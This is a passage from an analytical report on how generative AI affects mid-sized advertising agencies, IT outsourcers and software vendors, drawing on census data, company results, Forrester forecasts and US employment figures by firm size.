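The largest firms are holding companies such as Publicis, WPP and Omnicom, which bought its rival Interpublic in late 2025. They compete with smaller groups such as Stagwell and S4 Capital, which people in advertising often call mid-sized even though they employ thousands. Independent agencies range from two-person studios to Edelman, a public relations firm that also has thousands of staff. Many advertisers also have in-house teams.

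These layers make it hard to say which agencies are mid-sized. A 150-person agency owned by WPP is part of one of the largest firms in the industry, even if it has its own name and clients. Outside investors also own parts of many agencies that don't belong to a holding company. ContentGrip's *The agency model is dying and marketers need to adapt fast* cites a Forrester figure that 80 percent of the top 80 digital media agencies have taken private-equity or venture-capital money.

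Agency statistics exclude in-house teams. If a supermarket stops using an agency and hires ten designers instead, agency employment may fall by ten even though ten people still do the work.

### Job losses at British agencies

The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), a British trade body, counts its member agencies' staff every September. Its latest census, published in February (IPA, 2026), shows that staff numbers fell steeply at creative agencies and rose slightly at media agencies.

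| | September 2024 | September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at creative and other non-media agencies | 14,775 | 12,659 | −14.3% |
| Staff at media agencies | 12,012 | 12,304 | +2.4% |
| All staff | 26,787 | 24,963 | −6.8% |
| Staff aged 25 and under | 3,632 | 2,936 | −19.2% |
| Open vacancies | 1,149 | 680 | −40.8% |

According to The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out*, the drop in agency employment is only the fourth period of considerable annual decline since the 1980s. The others followed the early 1990s recession, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

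"Hollowed out" in that headline refers to creative jobs, not to mid-sized firms. The IPA's published figures divide agencies by the work they do, not by size, so they can't show whether agencies with 50 to 499 employees lost more staff than others. They also cover only IPA members, so an agency that left the institute would lower the total without cutting any jobs. The count for September 2026 should appear early in 2027 if the IPA keeps to the same timetable.

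### How much of the fall AI explains

Eight percent of agencies told the IPA that they had reduced their workforce in the previous 12 months as a direct result of AI, and 24 percent expected to do so in the next 12. Thirty percent of creative and other non-media agencies expected cuts, compared with 10 percent of media agencies. These percentages are shares of agencies rather than jobs, so AI could account for far more than 8 percent of the lost jobs if the agencies that had made cuts included several of the biggest employers.

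Agencies may also have used AI to avoid hiring, for example by not replacing a junior copywriter because AI now writes the first drafts, and they might not describe this as a workforce reduction. The IPA's figures imply between 150 and 900 redundancies over the year, depending on the measure used. At least half of the net loss of 1,824 jobs therefore came from not replacing people who left.

The decline among young staff fits this explanation, since juniors do much of the routine work. People aged 25 and under made up 13.6 percent of staff in 2024 but 38 percent of the net job losses over the following year. But their share was already falling. The Media Leader reports that it was 17.4 percent three years before the latest census. About two-thirds of the drop since then came before September 2024, when AI tools were much weaker. Agencies often stop recruiting graduates when business is poor,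 so AI is unlikely to be the only reason.

Weak finances are another likely cause. According to Forrester, as reported by CMOtech Asia, disappointing profits and forecasts at Dentsu, Interpublic, S4 Capital and WPP led to average staff cuts of about 8 percent in 2025. WPP cut 7,000 jobs worldwide between June 2024 and June 2025, probably including some at British agencies in the census. The Media Leader raises the possibility that companies are "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they are making because business is bad.

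A general slump or higher employment costs would also have affected media agencies, so neither easily explains why creative agencies did so much worse. AI might explain the gap, because it can produce words and pictures directly. But software also automates media buying, and media agencies still added staff. How agencies charge could explain part of the gap, because a media agency's commission doesn't shrink when its staff work faster.

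### Does size protect an agency?

If size protected agencies, the holding companies should all be doing well. In the third quarter of 2026, Publicis grew and WPP shrank.

| | Publicis | WPP |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, excluding costs passed on to clients | €3,808 million | £2,411 million |
| Underlying growth on a year earlier | +5.0% | −2.1% |
| Underlying growth expected | +4.5% to +5% in 2026 | low to mid-single-digit fall in the second half |
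| Operating margin | 18.2% in 2025 | 12% to 13% expected in 2026 |

The figures come from Publicis Groupe (2026) and Reuters' *WPP says turnaround on track as third-quarter revenue decline narrows* (2026). Underlying growth excludes the effects of acquisitions, disposals and exchange rates. *WPP sales return to growth as Cindy Rose’s turnaround gathers pace* (Koopman, 2026) reports that WPP's revenue, a different measure, rose in the same quarter. WPP's underlying decline was smaller than the second quarter's 2.8 percent.

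Media work appears to be important to Publicis's success. MediaPost's *Publicis Grew 5% In Q3, Maintains Full-Year Outlook* (2026) reports that the division covering media, commerce and influencer marketing brought in 62 percent of net revenue and grew at a high single-digit rate. Publicis Groupe says its creative work grew more slowly and its technology business was still shrinking worldwide. But WPP also has a large media business and resells advertising space, so this mix of work does not guarantee growth.

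Publicis also took business from other large groups. La Télé's *Publicis confirme ses prévisions annuelles après un solide 3e trimestre* (2026) reports that Publicis won PepsiCo's media account, which covers more than 200 markets, from Omnicom in September. Coca-Cola chose WPP and Omnicom for its global and North American media work, according to Forrester's *Advertising Agencies*. Mid-sized agencies lose nothing when an account moves from one large group to another. Few of them could run a campaign in 200 markets, so they probably weren't competing for PepsiCo's account.

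Smaller groups and independents have had mixed results too. *The PR Agency Consolidation Report* (Torossian, 2026) says that Stagwell grew in the first half of 2026 while Edelman cut 5 percent of its workforce. These figures come from a public relations trade site, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Still, their results don't suggest that bigger agencies always do better.

Holding companies may also be less attractive to clients looking for growth. In a survey by Google and the consultancy BCG, marketers ranked holding companies last in each of four growth areas and AI platforms first in three (Rijo, 2026, *Holding company agencies rank last in each of four growth areas*). Google sells AI platforms to marketers, so it had a commercial interest in this result.

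### The Omnicom merger and concentration

Omnicom's growth from buying Interpublic doesn't show that clients prefer large agencies. The Media Leader reports that Omnicom announced 4,000 job cuts after the deal and folded several agency networks into others. Such cuts often follow a merger because the combined company has two finance departments and competing agencies in the same city. In February 2026 Forrester wrote that Omnicom had scale and momentum but also "unresolved operational challenges".

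A merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by twice the product of the two firms' market shares. In a hypothetical market where the firms have shares of 12 and 8 percent, the index rises by 192 points. If counting the advertising that companies create and buy without an agency doubles the size of that market, the shares fall to 6 and 4 percent and the index rises by only 48 points.

The relevant market depends on the client. A soft-drinks company that needs a media agency in 200 countries has only a handful of possible suppliers, and the merger removed one of them. Engage's *Publicis Groupe* (2026) reports that Publicis's chief executive, Arthur Sadoun, says the industry is repositioning itself around three global players and expects Publicis to benefit. A restaurant chain in one region can choose among many agencies or buy its advertising directly from Google.

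The large groups can grow faster than other agencies and still lose share of all advertising spending. Their accounts don't show that share, but the advertising platforms seem to be growing faster than the groups. Google's search revenue was 19 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Forrester, and Publicis grew 5 percent in the third quarter. The comparison is rough, because Google's revenue is mostly advertisers' spending, while an agency's is what it earns for its services. Still, it gives little reason to think the merger has put a few agency groups in control of advertising as a whole.

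PepsiCo left Omnicom less than a year after the merger. One departure can't rule out market power, but a company whose clients found it hard to leave would be less likely to lose one of that size.

### Forrester's forecast for independent agencies

Forrester gives the most explicit forecast of a decline in mid-sized agencies. *The Future of Agencies in 2027* (Bhavin M., 2026) summarises its prediction that agencies will split into "orchestrators", which coordinate people, data and AI agents, and "executors", which produce the work. Forrester expects the winners to be boutique and large agencies that keep their best people and offer distinctive creative ideas.

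The argument that generative AI favors the largest agencies rests partly on the fixed cost of adopting it. Forrester expects half of the holding companies' revenue to pass through their own marketing software in 2027, while mid-sized and independent agencies use systems that other companies build. Relying on outside systems is a disadvantage only if they are clearly worse than the holding companies' own.

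Forrester also predicts that about 20 percent of the world's independent agencies will face acquisition, staff cuts or closure. According to the Russian trade publication Sostav.ru's *к 2027 году каждый пятый независимый рекламный бизнес может уйти с рынка* (2026), Forrester's reasons are that clients will make more content themselves and that advertising platforms will put pressure on agencies that offer a bit of everything. Agencies that grow by adding staff and billable hours are most at risk, while those with strong strategic or technical skills should do better.

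MediaPost's *Forrester Predicts Indie Agency Sector Will Shrink By 20% In 2027* (2026) describes a shrinking sector, but the 20 percent includes agencies that are acquired or cut staff as well as those that close. Brinsa (2026), in *Agencies Are Saving Money for Someone Else*, points out that an acquisition can preserve an agency's work and staff, and that an agency that cuts jobs is still in business. Forrester puts the number of independents at 50,000, so 20 percent is 10,000 agencies. If 5,000 were acquired, 4,000 cut staff and 1,000 closed, the number of independents would fall by 12 percent, but only 2 percent would close.

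The forecast is hard to interpret without knowing how many agencies would sell, shrink or close anyway, as some do every year. It also concerns ownership more than size. Most of the world's 50,000 independents are probably small, and the 10,000 in the forecast could be mostly agencies with fewer than 50 employees. If so, the forecast could come true without the number of mid-sized agencies falling.

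Forrester's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. *Predictions 2021* (Hogan, Sanford-Chung and colleagues, 2020) said AI would make agencies "smaller but smarter", which is too vague to test. For 2025, Forrester predicted that companies would do less marketing in-house because agencies were ahead in using AI. AdNews' *Forrester* gives the figures behind this prediction: 61 percent of agencies used generative AI, while only 17 percent of US consumer-marketing executives said their in-house agency did. By October 2026, Forrester was forecasting the opposite, that large companies would produce up to 60 percent of their templated content in-house.

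Forrester expected that in 2026 either Havas would buy Dentsu's international business or WPP would restructure for a sale to private equity or Accenture. At the end of October, WPP was still reporting results as a separate company and pursuing its own turnaround. Forrester was more accurate in expecting many advertisers to review their agencies, as both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo did. It also forecast a 15 percent cut in agency jobs for 2026. The next IPA census will only partly test this forecast because it covers only Britain and only the months up to September.

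### In-house teams and self-service tools

Clients were moving work in-house long before generative AI. Forrester describes two decades of this shift and says it has made creative work more of a commodity. AI makes the shift easier because a small team can now produce many versions of an advertisement. Sostav.ru reports that 67 percent of marketing executives at consumer companies call expanding their in-house creative and production resources a priority for the next 12 months. The survey figure measures plans rather than cancelled agency contracts, and some of these companies may expand their own teams without dropping an agency.

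Companies that sell to other businesses are also holding back on agency spending. In Forrester's *Shrinking Budgets And Rising Expectations Challenge B2B Agency Partnerships*, the share of marketers expecting to spend more on agencies fell in a year by 10 percentage points for content creation and 14 points for digital marketing. Yet AdNews' *Forrester* (2026) reports that 93 percent of such companies still use agencies in some way, and that 46 percent of marketing leaders expect their agency budgets to stay the same. Clients seem to be buying less of certain services rather than giving up agencies.

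Clients' procurement departments have pushed down agencies' fees for years, which is why, according to Forrester, agencies turned to selling media, technology and data. When these departments know that AI has cut the time a job takes, they have a new argument for a discount. It would therefore be hard to say how much of a lower fee is due to AI and how much to procurement pressure.

Self-service tools let advertisers bypass agencies without building an in-house team. An advertiser can give Google or Meta a budget and a goal, and the platform's software decides who sees the advertisement and how much to bid for each view. Forrester says media buying used to depend on traders' skill and is now "the push of a button". These tools are most useful to a company with one or two products and no marketing department, such as a local furniture shop. Such a company's previous agency was more likely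 to be small or mid-sized than part of a large group like WPP.

An important weakness of the tools is that the platforms also measure the results. A platform has a reason to credit itself with sales that would have happened anyway, and it won't usually advise a client to move money to a competitor. Large advertisers that use many platforms therefore still have reason to pay someone independent to compare the platforms. A media agency that resells advertising space is not entirely independent either, since it earns more when the client buys the space it owns.

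Media agencies in Britain grew, though they should have suffered first if self-service tools were the main cause of agencies' losses. Larger advertisers may need more help as the number of platforms increases, or total spending may have risen enough to offset the work that agencies lost. Small agencies outside the IPA could have fared very differently.

### Who keeps the savings?

Agencies are trying to save money with AI. In a 2026 study by Forrester and the 4As, the US agencies' trade body, nine in ten agencies used generative AI, and staff productivity was the main aim for 81 percent, according to destinationCRM's *U.S. Marketing Agencies Use AI to Cut Costs*. MediaPost's *4As, Forrester* (2026) reports that agencies are using AI to raise margins at the expense of growth. One holding-company chief executive told Forrester, "By 2028, we'll double profits and halve the people."

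The holding companies' results don't yet show a rapid rise in margins. Publicis has the highest margin in the industry and expects only a slight improvement in 2026. A group with a 15 percent margin would need to reach 30 percent to double its profits on the same revenue. Agencies have cut many jobs, so margins should be rising quickly if agencies are keeping most of the savings. Weak sales and redundancy costs could hide some of the gain, and WPP's figures probably reflect both.

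Clients are in a good position to claim the savings. They can see how many hours an agency bills and ask for competing offers, and many now have an in-house team that could do the work. Forrester's *The Cost Of AI Productivity Is Less Creativity* says AI is removing fees as well as costs. The shift from retainers to projects should make fees fall faster, because a client that negotiates a price for each job doesn't have to wait for an annual renewal.

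AI suppliers also take a share. Brinsa cites Salesforce, a business-software company that sells 100,000 credits for $500 and charges 20 credits, or about ten cents, for a standard action by an AI agent. A campaign that needed 50,000 such actions would cost $5,000, before other charges. An agency on a fixed fee would bear the extra cost if the agents took more steps than expected. Forrester warns that AI could cost more than the staff it was meant to replace.

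Advertising platforms can also gain if clients use their savings on production to buy more advertising. When competitors do this, they bid against each other for the same audience and the price of reaching it rises. Some of the savings then go to Google or Meta, even if neither supplied the AI. Google's rising search revenue is consistent with this, but other causes, such as more online shopping, could explain it equally well.

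Clients probably keep the largest share of AI's savings on routine creative work, while agencies keep more where a fixed fee or a media margin prevents clients from seeing how many hours the work took. This is inferred from how contracts work and the fact that margins have not risen, because no one has published a large set of agency fees and costs from before and after AI. If so, most creative agencies have less pricing power than before, even though there are fewer large groups.

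### Do mid-sized agencies do worse?

A mid-sized agency that bills for production by the hour may lose income from both its smaller clients, who can use self-service tools, and its larger ones, who can build in-house teams.

So far, this is mostly a forecast. In the British census, creative agencies lost staff and media agencies gained them, and the holding companies' results show that a very large group can shrink too. On this evidence, the kind of work an agency does and how it charges matter more than its size. A mid-sized media agency may be safer than a large creative one. Private-equity investors also seem to see a future for some mid-sized agencies. ContentGrip names Brainlabs, MSQ and Wpromote among the firms where it expects more deals, and says investors want recurring revenue and technology that can grow with the business.

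Such deals could still remove mid-sized firms from the statistics. If an investor combined five agencies of 120 people each, five mid-sized firms would become one firm of 600, even if every client and employee stayed. To separate this from real decline, researchers would need to track the revenue and staff of the same agencies starting before ChatGPT's release, group them by original size, and include those that changed owners. They would also need to count in-house teams, because official statistics class a designer who moves from an agency to a supermarket as a retail worker.

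## Software and IT services

Generative AI can write code faster and more cheaply than people, but its effect on a software firm depends on what the firm sells. A custom development shop builds a program for one client, usually at an hourly rate or a fixed price. An IT outsourcer such as Accenture or Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) runs and maintains large companies' systems for years and has traditionally charged for its staff's time. A subscription software company builds one product and rents it to many customers, often at a monthly price per user.

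Generative AI makes code cheaper to write, which reduces the hours that development shops and outsourcers can bill. Subscription software companies don't bill by the hour, so cheaper code lowers their costs, but it also makes it cheaper for rivals to copy their products and for customers to build their own.

### Mid-tier outsourcers are growing faster

Two well-known mid-tier Indian outsourcers, Persistent Systems and Coforge, are growing faster than India's largest outsourcers. This counts against the claim that AI squeezes mid-sized firms. The table compares revenue in July to September 2026 with the previous three months.

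| Firm | Group | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | Large | 2.3% |
| Infosys | Large | 1.2% |
| TCS | Large | 0.5% |
| Wipro | Large | 0% |
| Persistent Systems | Mid-tier | 7.8% |
| Coforge | Mid-tier | 3.8%, excluding acquisitions |

The large firms' figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), and Coforge's from EconoTimes' *Coforge Raises FY27 Margin Guidance as Q2 Contract Intake Hits $1.04 Billion* (2026). Persistent's figure is in dollars, while HCLTech, Infosys, TCS and Coforge report theirs in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates. Persistent's chief executive, Sandeep Kalra, says the company grew 20.0 percent over the whole year.

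Coforge's revenue rose 40.1 percent over the year, but much of that came from buying Encora, another software engineering firm. Dina (2026), in *Coforge says AI lifted margins. Rivals see 'AI deflation'*, pointed out in July that Coforge had announced rapid growth without saying how much of it was organic (not from acquisitions). The 3.8 percent in the table is organic growth for a single quarter. It would add up to about 16 percent over a year if it continued, but one quarter is weak evidence that it will.

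The large firms' revenue growth forecasts are modest. Infosys cut its forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5–3 percent to 1–2 percent, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*. HCLTech expects growth of 2.5–4 percent (Dhruvaraj (2026), in *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21% YoY, narrows FY27 revenue guidance*).

TCS's revenue growth looks much stronger in rupees than in dollars. Business Today's *TCS Q2 FY27 results* (2026) reports that revenue rose 11.2 percent over the year in rupees, but the rupee had weakened. Coforge's April–June revenue rose 33 percent in dollars and 49 percent in rupees, which implies that a dollar was worth about 12 percent more rupees than a year earlier. If the exchange rate had a similar effect in the next quarter, TCS's revenue in dollars was roughly flat.

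Larger firms don't always grow more slowly, however. Accenture is much larger than any of the Indian firms, and its revenue rose 6.2 percent to $18.68 billion in the three months to August (24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026)). Accenture (2026) says this was above the top of its forecast range. Tech Mahindra, another large Indian firm, grew by 7.2 percent, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

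These "mid-tier" firms are also far bigger than a mid-sized firm with 50 to 499 employees. Persistent Systems (2026) had revenue of $1.7 billion in the year to June, and Coforge (2025) has more than 45,000 staff. A local IT company with 200 staff could be losing clients while both thrive.

Persistent and Coforge may not be typical of the mid-tier either. The bank BNP Paribas reviewed 15 Indian outsourcers, ten of them mid-cap. According to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026), the bank expects organic revenue to be lower this fiscal year than last, and acquisitions to make up part of the difference.

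As with agencies, acquisitions can reduce the number of mid-tier firms even when those firms aren't losing sales. Coforge has absorbed Encora, and Persistent has secured about 94 percent of the shares of Nagarro, another engineering company, but has not completed the purchase. Even when mid-tier firms grow rapidly, the industry changes slowly. Persistent and Coforge had combined revenue of $1.14 billion in the latest quarter, slightly more than the roughly $1.09 billion by which Accenture's quarterly revenue grew in a year.

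### Profit margins and the weak rupee

TCS is still much more profitable than the two mid-tier firms. Its net profit was about 19 percent of revenue in July to September, compared with 11.2 percent at Persistent and about 9.4 percent at Coforge in the previous quarter.

Operating margins, which exclude interest and tax, show a similar gap. A year ago they were 25.2 percent at TCS, excluding severance pay (The Week, *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins*, 2025), 21.0 percent at Infosys (Infosys, 2025) and 14 percent at Coforge. Persistent's latest is 15.0 percent, and Coforge aims for 16 percent this fiscal year. The large firms may have lower costs or more pricing power, but margins alone can't show which.

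Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that AI has reduced prices and revenue for traditional IT work but is helping outsourcers maintain their margins. If so, clients are receiving a good part of the savings from AI.

The weak rupee could also explain why margins have held up, because Indian outsourcers earn much of their revenue abroad and pay many of their staff in rupees. Suppose a firm earns $100 and spends $80, including $50 on salaries in India. If a dollar buys 12 percent more rupees, those salaries cost about $45 and the firm's margin rises from 20 to about 25 percent. It could then cut its prices by several percent and keep its margin at about 20 percent, even if AI had not reduced its costs.

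TCS's 15 percent rise in net profit over the year is also hard to interpret, partly because TCS had severance costs in the earlier quarter. Accenture's operating income rose 39.7 percent, largely because it had recorded restructuring charges a year earlier. Neither increase is good evidence that AI has given outsourcers more pricing power.

### From hours to outcomes

Some outsourcers use the term "AI deflation" for the revenue they lose when AI speeds up their work. Dina writes that HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said revenue would fall by 3 to 5 percent. This conflicts with the company's forecast of growth. Vijayakumar may have meant that AI would remove 3 to 5 percent of revenue from existing work. HCLTech would then need new business worth between 5.5 and 9 percent of revenue to meet its forecast.

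BNP Paribas found that clients are demanding a share of the productivity gains, which shrinks revenue from older contracts and pushes prices down. Venu Lambu, head of the outsourcer LTM, said companies are competing for traditional large deals at prices that have become "a bit unmanageable". Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) listed AI-led pricing pressure, economic uncertainty and geopolitical instability among the causes of weak demand.

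Contracts billed by the hour automatically pass AI's savings to the client, as they do for agencies. Many long contracts instead set a fee that falls each year because the client expects the outsourcer to become more efficient. Suppose a bank pays $10 million a year for maintenance that costs the outsourcer $8 million, and the fee falls by 8 percent a year. If AI reduces costs by 10 percent a year, the outsourcer's margin rises from 20 to 27 percent by the fifth year, but if AI reduces costs by only 5 percent, the margin falls to 9 percent.

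An outcome-based contract pays for a result, such as each support request that the outsourcer resolves. Suppose the price is $5 per request and staff cost $4 per request. If AI can handle half the requests for 50 cents each, the average cost falls to $2.25 and the profit per request rises from $1 to $2.75. The outsourcer keeps this gain only until a competitor offers the client a price of $3. The client and the outsourcer also have to agree on what counts as resolved, since a chatbot can close a request without solving the problem.

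TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, describes deals with Porsche and Best Buy as a new kind of "transformation partnership", in which TCS and the client build reusable AI platforms (IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026)). Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, says the company is embracing AI efficiencies because they create value for clients (Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*). Business Standard reports that Indian outsourcers are seeking smaller, shorter AI projects, which have better margins than the big contracts. These reports don't show how much of the industry's revenue now comes from contracts priced by outcomes instead of hours.

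Revenue that companies label as AI is growing. TCS puts its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, just over a tenth of its total, and HCLTech's quarterly "advanced AI" revenue rose 78 percent in a year to $219 million. Each company defines AI revenue differently, and some of it could be existing work relabeled. If TCS's AI revenue grew while its total revenue stayed roughly flat in dollars, its other revenue must have fallen.

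Outcome-based contracts put more risk on the supplier, which could favor large outsourcers. A firm with 200 contracts can absorb a few bad estimates, while a 150-person firm with three big clients might not survive one. Shorter projects could help smaller firms, which can bid for a three-month job even if they couldn't staff a five-year contract with a global bank.

### Junior hiring and the staffing pyramid

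Outsourcers rely on a staffing pyramid, in which a few experienced people supervise many juniors. Suppose a project employs two seniors, each billed at $60 an hour and costing $45, and eight juniors, each billed at $30 and costing $18. The outsourcer makes a profit of $126 an hour, $96 of it from the juniors. If AI lets four juniors do the work of eight and the client still pays by the hour, revenue falls by a third and profit by 38 percent.

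*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether AI will permanently turn the pyramid into a diamond, with fewer juniors at the bottom and more experienced staff in the middle. Each firm in the model has a fixed number of tasks, which seniors and juniors share. Each senior can do more tasks than a junior. Juniors learn by working, and some become seniors each year.

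The long-run shape depends on how quickly people leave and learn. For the number of seniors to stay constant, newly qualified juniors must replace the seniors who leave, which gives

juniors per senior = *d*ₕ / ((1 − *d*ₗ) × *q*)

where *d*ₕ and *d*ₗ are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year, and *q* is the share of juniors who learn enough to become seniors. If a fifth of each group leaves and a tenth of juniors qualify, there are 2.5 juniors for every senior. If AI tripled the share who qualify, there would be about 0.8, and the pyramid would become a diamond.

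The formula doesn't include productivity, so AI that only makes people faster leaves the firm's long-run shape unchanged. It can still reduce junior hiring severely for a while. Suppose a firm has 100 seniors, who each do two units of work, and 250 juniors, who each do one, for 450 units in total. If AI doubles everyone's output and the workload stays the same, the seniors can do 400 units themselves, which leaves work for only 25 juniors. As seniors leave, the number of juniors recovers to 61 after a year and eventually reaches 125, alongside 50 seniors. The firm is then half its original size, with the same ratio of juniors to seniors.

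In the model, a large enough change can also make firms swing between too few juniors and too many. People who start their careers during a hiring freeze lose the chance to learn, and the resulting shortage of seniors helps those who start later. A firm that stops hiring saves money at first but may lack experienced staff later. That shortage does more harm if the firm can't replace their knowledge of its systems by recruiting from outside.

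The model's assumption of a fixed amount of work is doubtful for software. If cheaper code led clients to order more of it, firms might need to cut fewer junior programmers or none. Whether AI speeds up learning is also uncertain. Friebel and colleagues cite evidence that AI helps new workers improve faster in some jobs, but also that students who rely on it do worse when they lose access to it. If juniors learned less because AI did their work, then under the formula firms would need more juniors per senior.

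Employment studies suggest that some firms are already hiring fewer juniors. Friebel and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found a 16 percent decline in early-career hiring in fields exposed to AI, while demand for senior workers stayed stable. They also cite Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), who studied 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that adopters mainly reorganised tasks instead of reducing headcount, even though early-career employment fell. These studies all cover much more than IT outsourcing.

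The outsourcers' headcounts don't yet show a lasting change. In October 2025 TCS reported a drop of about 20,000 staff, while Infosys reported an increase of more than 8,000. TCS had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026. Outsourcers hired strongly in that quarter, but Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs told Business Standard that graduates usually start between July and December. Ramamoorthy sees no material evidence that AI has changed the companies' staffing models.

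A long hiring freeze at the largest outsourcers could also hurt mid-sized IT firms. Large companies train many people who later work elsewhere, so if they hired fewer graduates for several years, smaller firms would have to train more of their own or pay more for experienced staff.

### What very large AI rewrites show about development shops

A 2026 project shows how much code one engineer can now produce with AI agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

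*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a similar project at GitHub, which rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team one or two years. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per person, a team of eight would cost $1.6 million a year. The AI bill excludes the wages of the people who supervised and supported the work, so the saving is smaller than these figures suggest.

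Rewriting existing software suits AI agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, so an agent can check much of its work automatically. It can give both versions the same input, compare their output, fix any differences and repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone. The tests can still miss faults, such as a security hole that none of them looks for.

A development shop's client rarely has a finished program to copy. A hotel might want a better booking system without knowing which features its staff need. Someone has to interview the staff, settle disagreements, connect the system to the payment provider and decide when it is good enough. Suppose the project takes 1,000 hours, including 400 hours of coding. If AI cut the coding time by 90 percent, the project would still take 640 hours.

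Bun and GitHub's agent are also unusual because their owners sell AI coding tools. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. The engineers knew the software well, and publicised successes are weak evidence of how often similar projects fail. Neither case shows what the new code would cost to maintain over five years, or whether a client would trust an outside firm to do the same work.

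Generative AI probably affects development shops most in rewriting old systems and other work with clear tests. A three-person shop might now take on a job that once needed 30 programmers, and a client with one good engineer might not hire a shop at all. A 100-person shop that charges by the hour would lose revenue on such jobs unless it won many more of them. A shop that knows an industry well and helps clients decide what to build can sell that advice as well as code. Demand for freelancers who build AI systems has held up, so cheaper code does not reduce demand for every kind of programmer.

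### Subscription software and the 2026 fall in share prices

Shares in subscription software companies fell in 2026 as investors worried that AI would help customers build their own tools and competitors copy existing ones. AI could also reduce sales without replacing the software. If a company pays $50 a month for software for each of its 200 support staff, it spends $120,000 a year. If AI lets it manage with 150 people, the bill falls to $90,000, even though the company has renewed its subscription.

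A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so it can fall sharply before sales do. In a simple formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect. With a profit of $100 million, a required return of 10 percent and expected growth of 6 percent, the company is worth $2.5 billion. If investors cut their growth forecast to 4 percent, it is worth about $1.67 billion, a third less, even if it has lost no customers. If they still expected 6 percent growth but required an 11 percent return, its value would fall by a fifth, and the reason might have nothing to do with AI.

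The outsourcers' share prices have diverged widely from their results. TCS's shares had fallen 35.7 percent in 2026 by early October, while its revenue was roughly flat in dollars. The companies that BNP Paribas reviewed had lost about 23 percent of their value before reporting their latest results. Those results were weak but better than investors had feared, and the shares then rose by a median of 5 percent. Software companies' shares may also have fallen too far, or investors may have recognised a real problem early.

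Revenue and renewals are better tests, but they change slowly. If a vendor sells three-year contracts, about a third of them expire each year, so losing 15 percent of the expiring customers reduces revenue by only 5 percent in the first year. A count of renewals also leaves out the loss from customers who renew for fewer users. The most useful measure is how much all of last year's customers spend this year, with those who left counted as zero, because it includes both kinds of loss.

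Vendors can protect themselves by charging for usage instead of per user, which would make their revenue less dependent on how many people their customers employ. Salesforce already sells credits for actions by AI agents, as Brinsa noted in discussing agencies' costs.

For most customers, building a replacement for a major system still looks too expensive. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, typical AI budgets for 2026 left only about $3,000 for development at firms with fewer than 500 employees and about $93,000 at larger ones. GitHub's AI bill was higher than either amount, and GitHub has far more programming expertise than most companies. A customer that built its own accounting software would also have to maintain it, secure it and keep it up to date with tax law.

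Simple tools are more vulnerable to being replaced by software that customers build themselves. Suppose a scheduling tool costs $30 per user per month, and a company could build and maintain its own for $15,000 a year. A business with 100 users would save $21,000 a year by building it, while one with ten users pays only $3,600 a year and should keep the subscription. Because the cost of an in-house tool is largely fixed, a vendor of simple software is most likely to lose its larger customers first.

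Mid-sized vendors could lose more than the largest platforms if they sell a single feature that AI can copy or a platform can add to its own product. The largest platforms often hold a company's official records, which are risky and expensive to move, as *The Headless Firm* argues. They can also add a new tool to an existing contract at little extra cost. But they have more products that AI could replace because they serve so many industries, and big customers have the most reason to build alternatives.

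A vendor's product may therefore matter more than its size. A 200-person company that makes software for dental clinics may have patient records, connections to insurers and knowledge of the relevant regulations, all of which are harder to copy than its code. A company of the same size that turns spreadsheets into charts has much less protection against copying. Testing these predictions would require tracking the same vendors over several years, as with agencies, but measuring what their customers spend.

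## Firm sizes, concentration and markups across industries

US employment data don't show mid-sized firms steadily falling behind other firms since ChatGPT's release. The most frequently published figures come from the payroll company ADP (2025), which defines medium-sized businesses as those with 50 to 499 employees. Evidence on concentration and markups comes mostly from publicly traded companies, so it provides little information about mid-sized firms.

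### Employment at mid-sized firms

In the year to November 2023, employment grew by 2.8 percent at medium-sized businesses and 2.0 percent at all businesses, according to Haver Analytics' *ADP Employment Increase Is Modest in November*. In the year to November 2025, it grew by 0.7 percent at medium-sized businesses and 0.6 percent at all businesses, but fell by 0.2 percent at businesses with fewer than 50 employees (Haver Analytics' *ADP Employment Declines in November*). Medium-sized businesses therefore gained a little share of employment in the first period and held it in the second, when large businesses must have grown fastest for the average to reach 0.6 percent.

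The pattern changed in early 2026, as these monthly changes in jobs show.

| | Under 50 employees | 50–499 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −120,000 | +51,000 | +39,000 |
| February 2026 | +61,000 | −6,000 | +11,000 |
| March 2026 | +85,000 | −20,000 | −4,000 |
| July 2026 | +23,000 | +8,000 | +13,000 |

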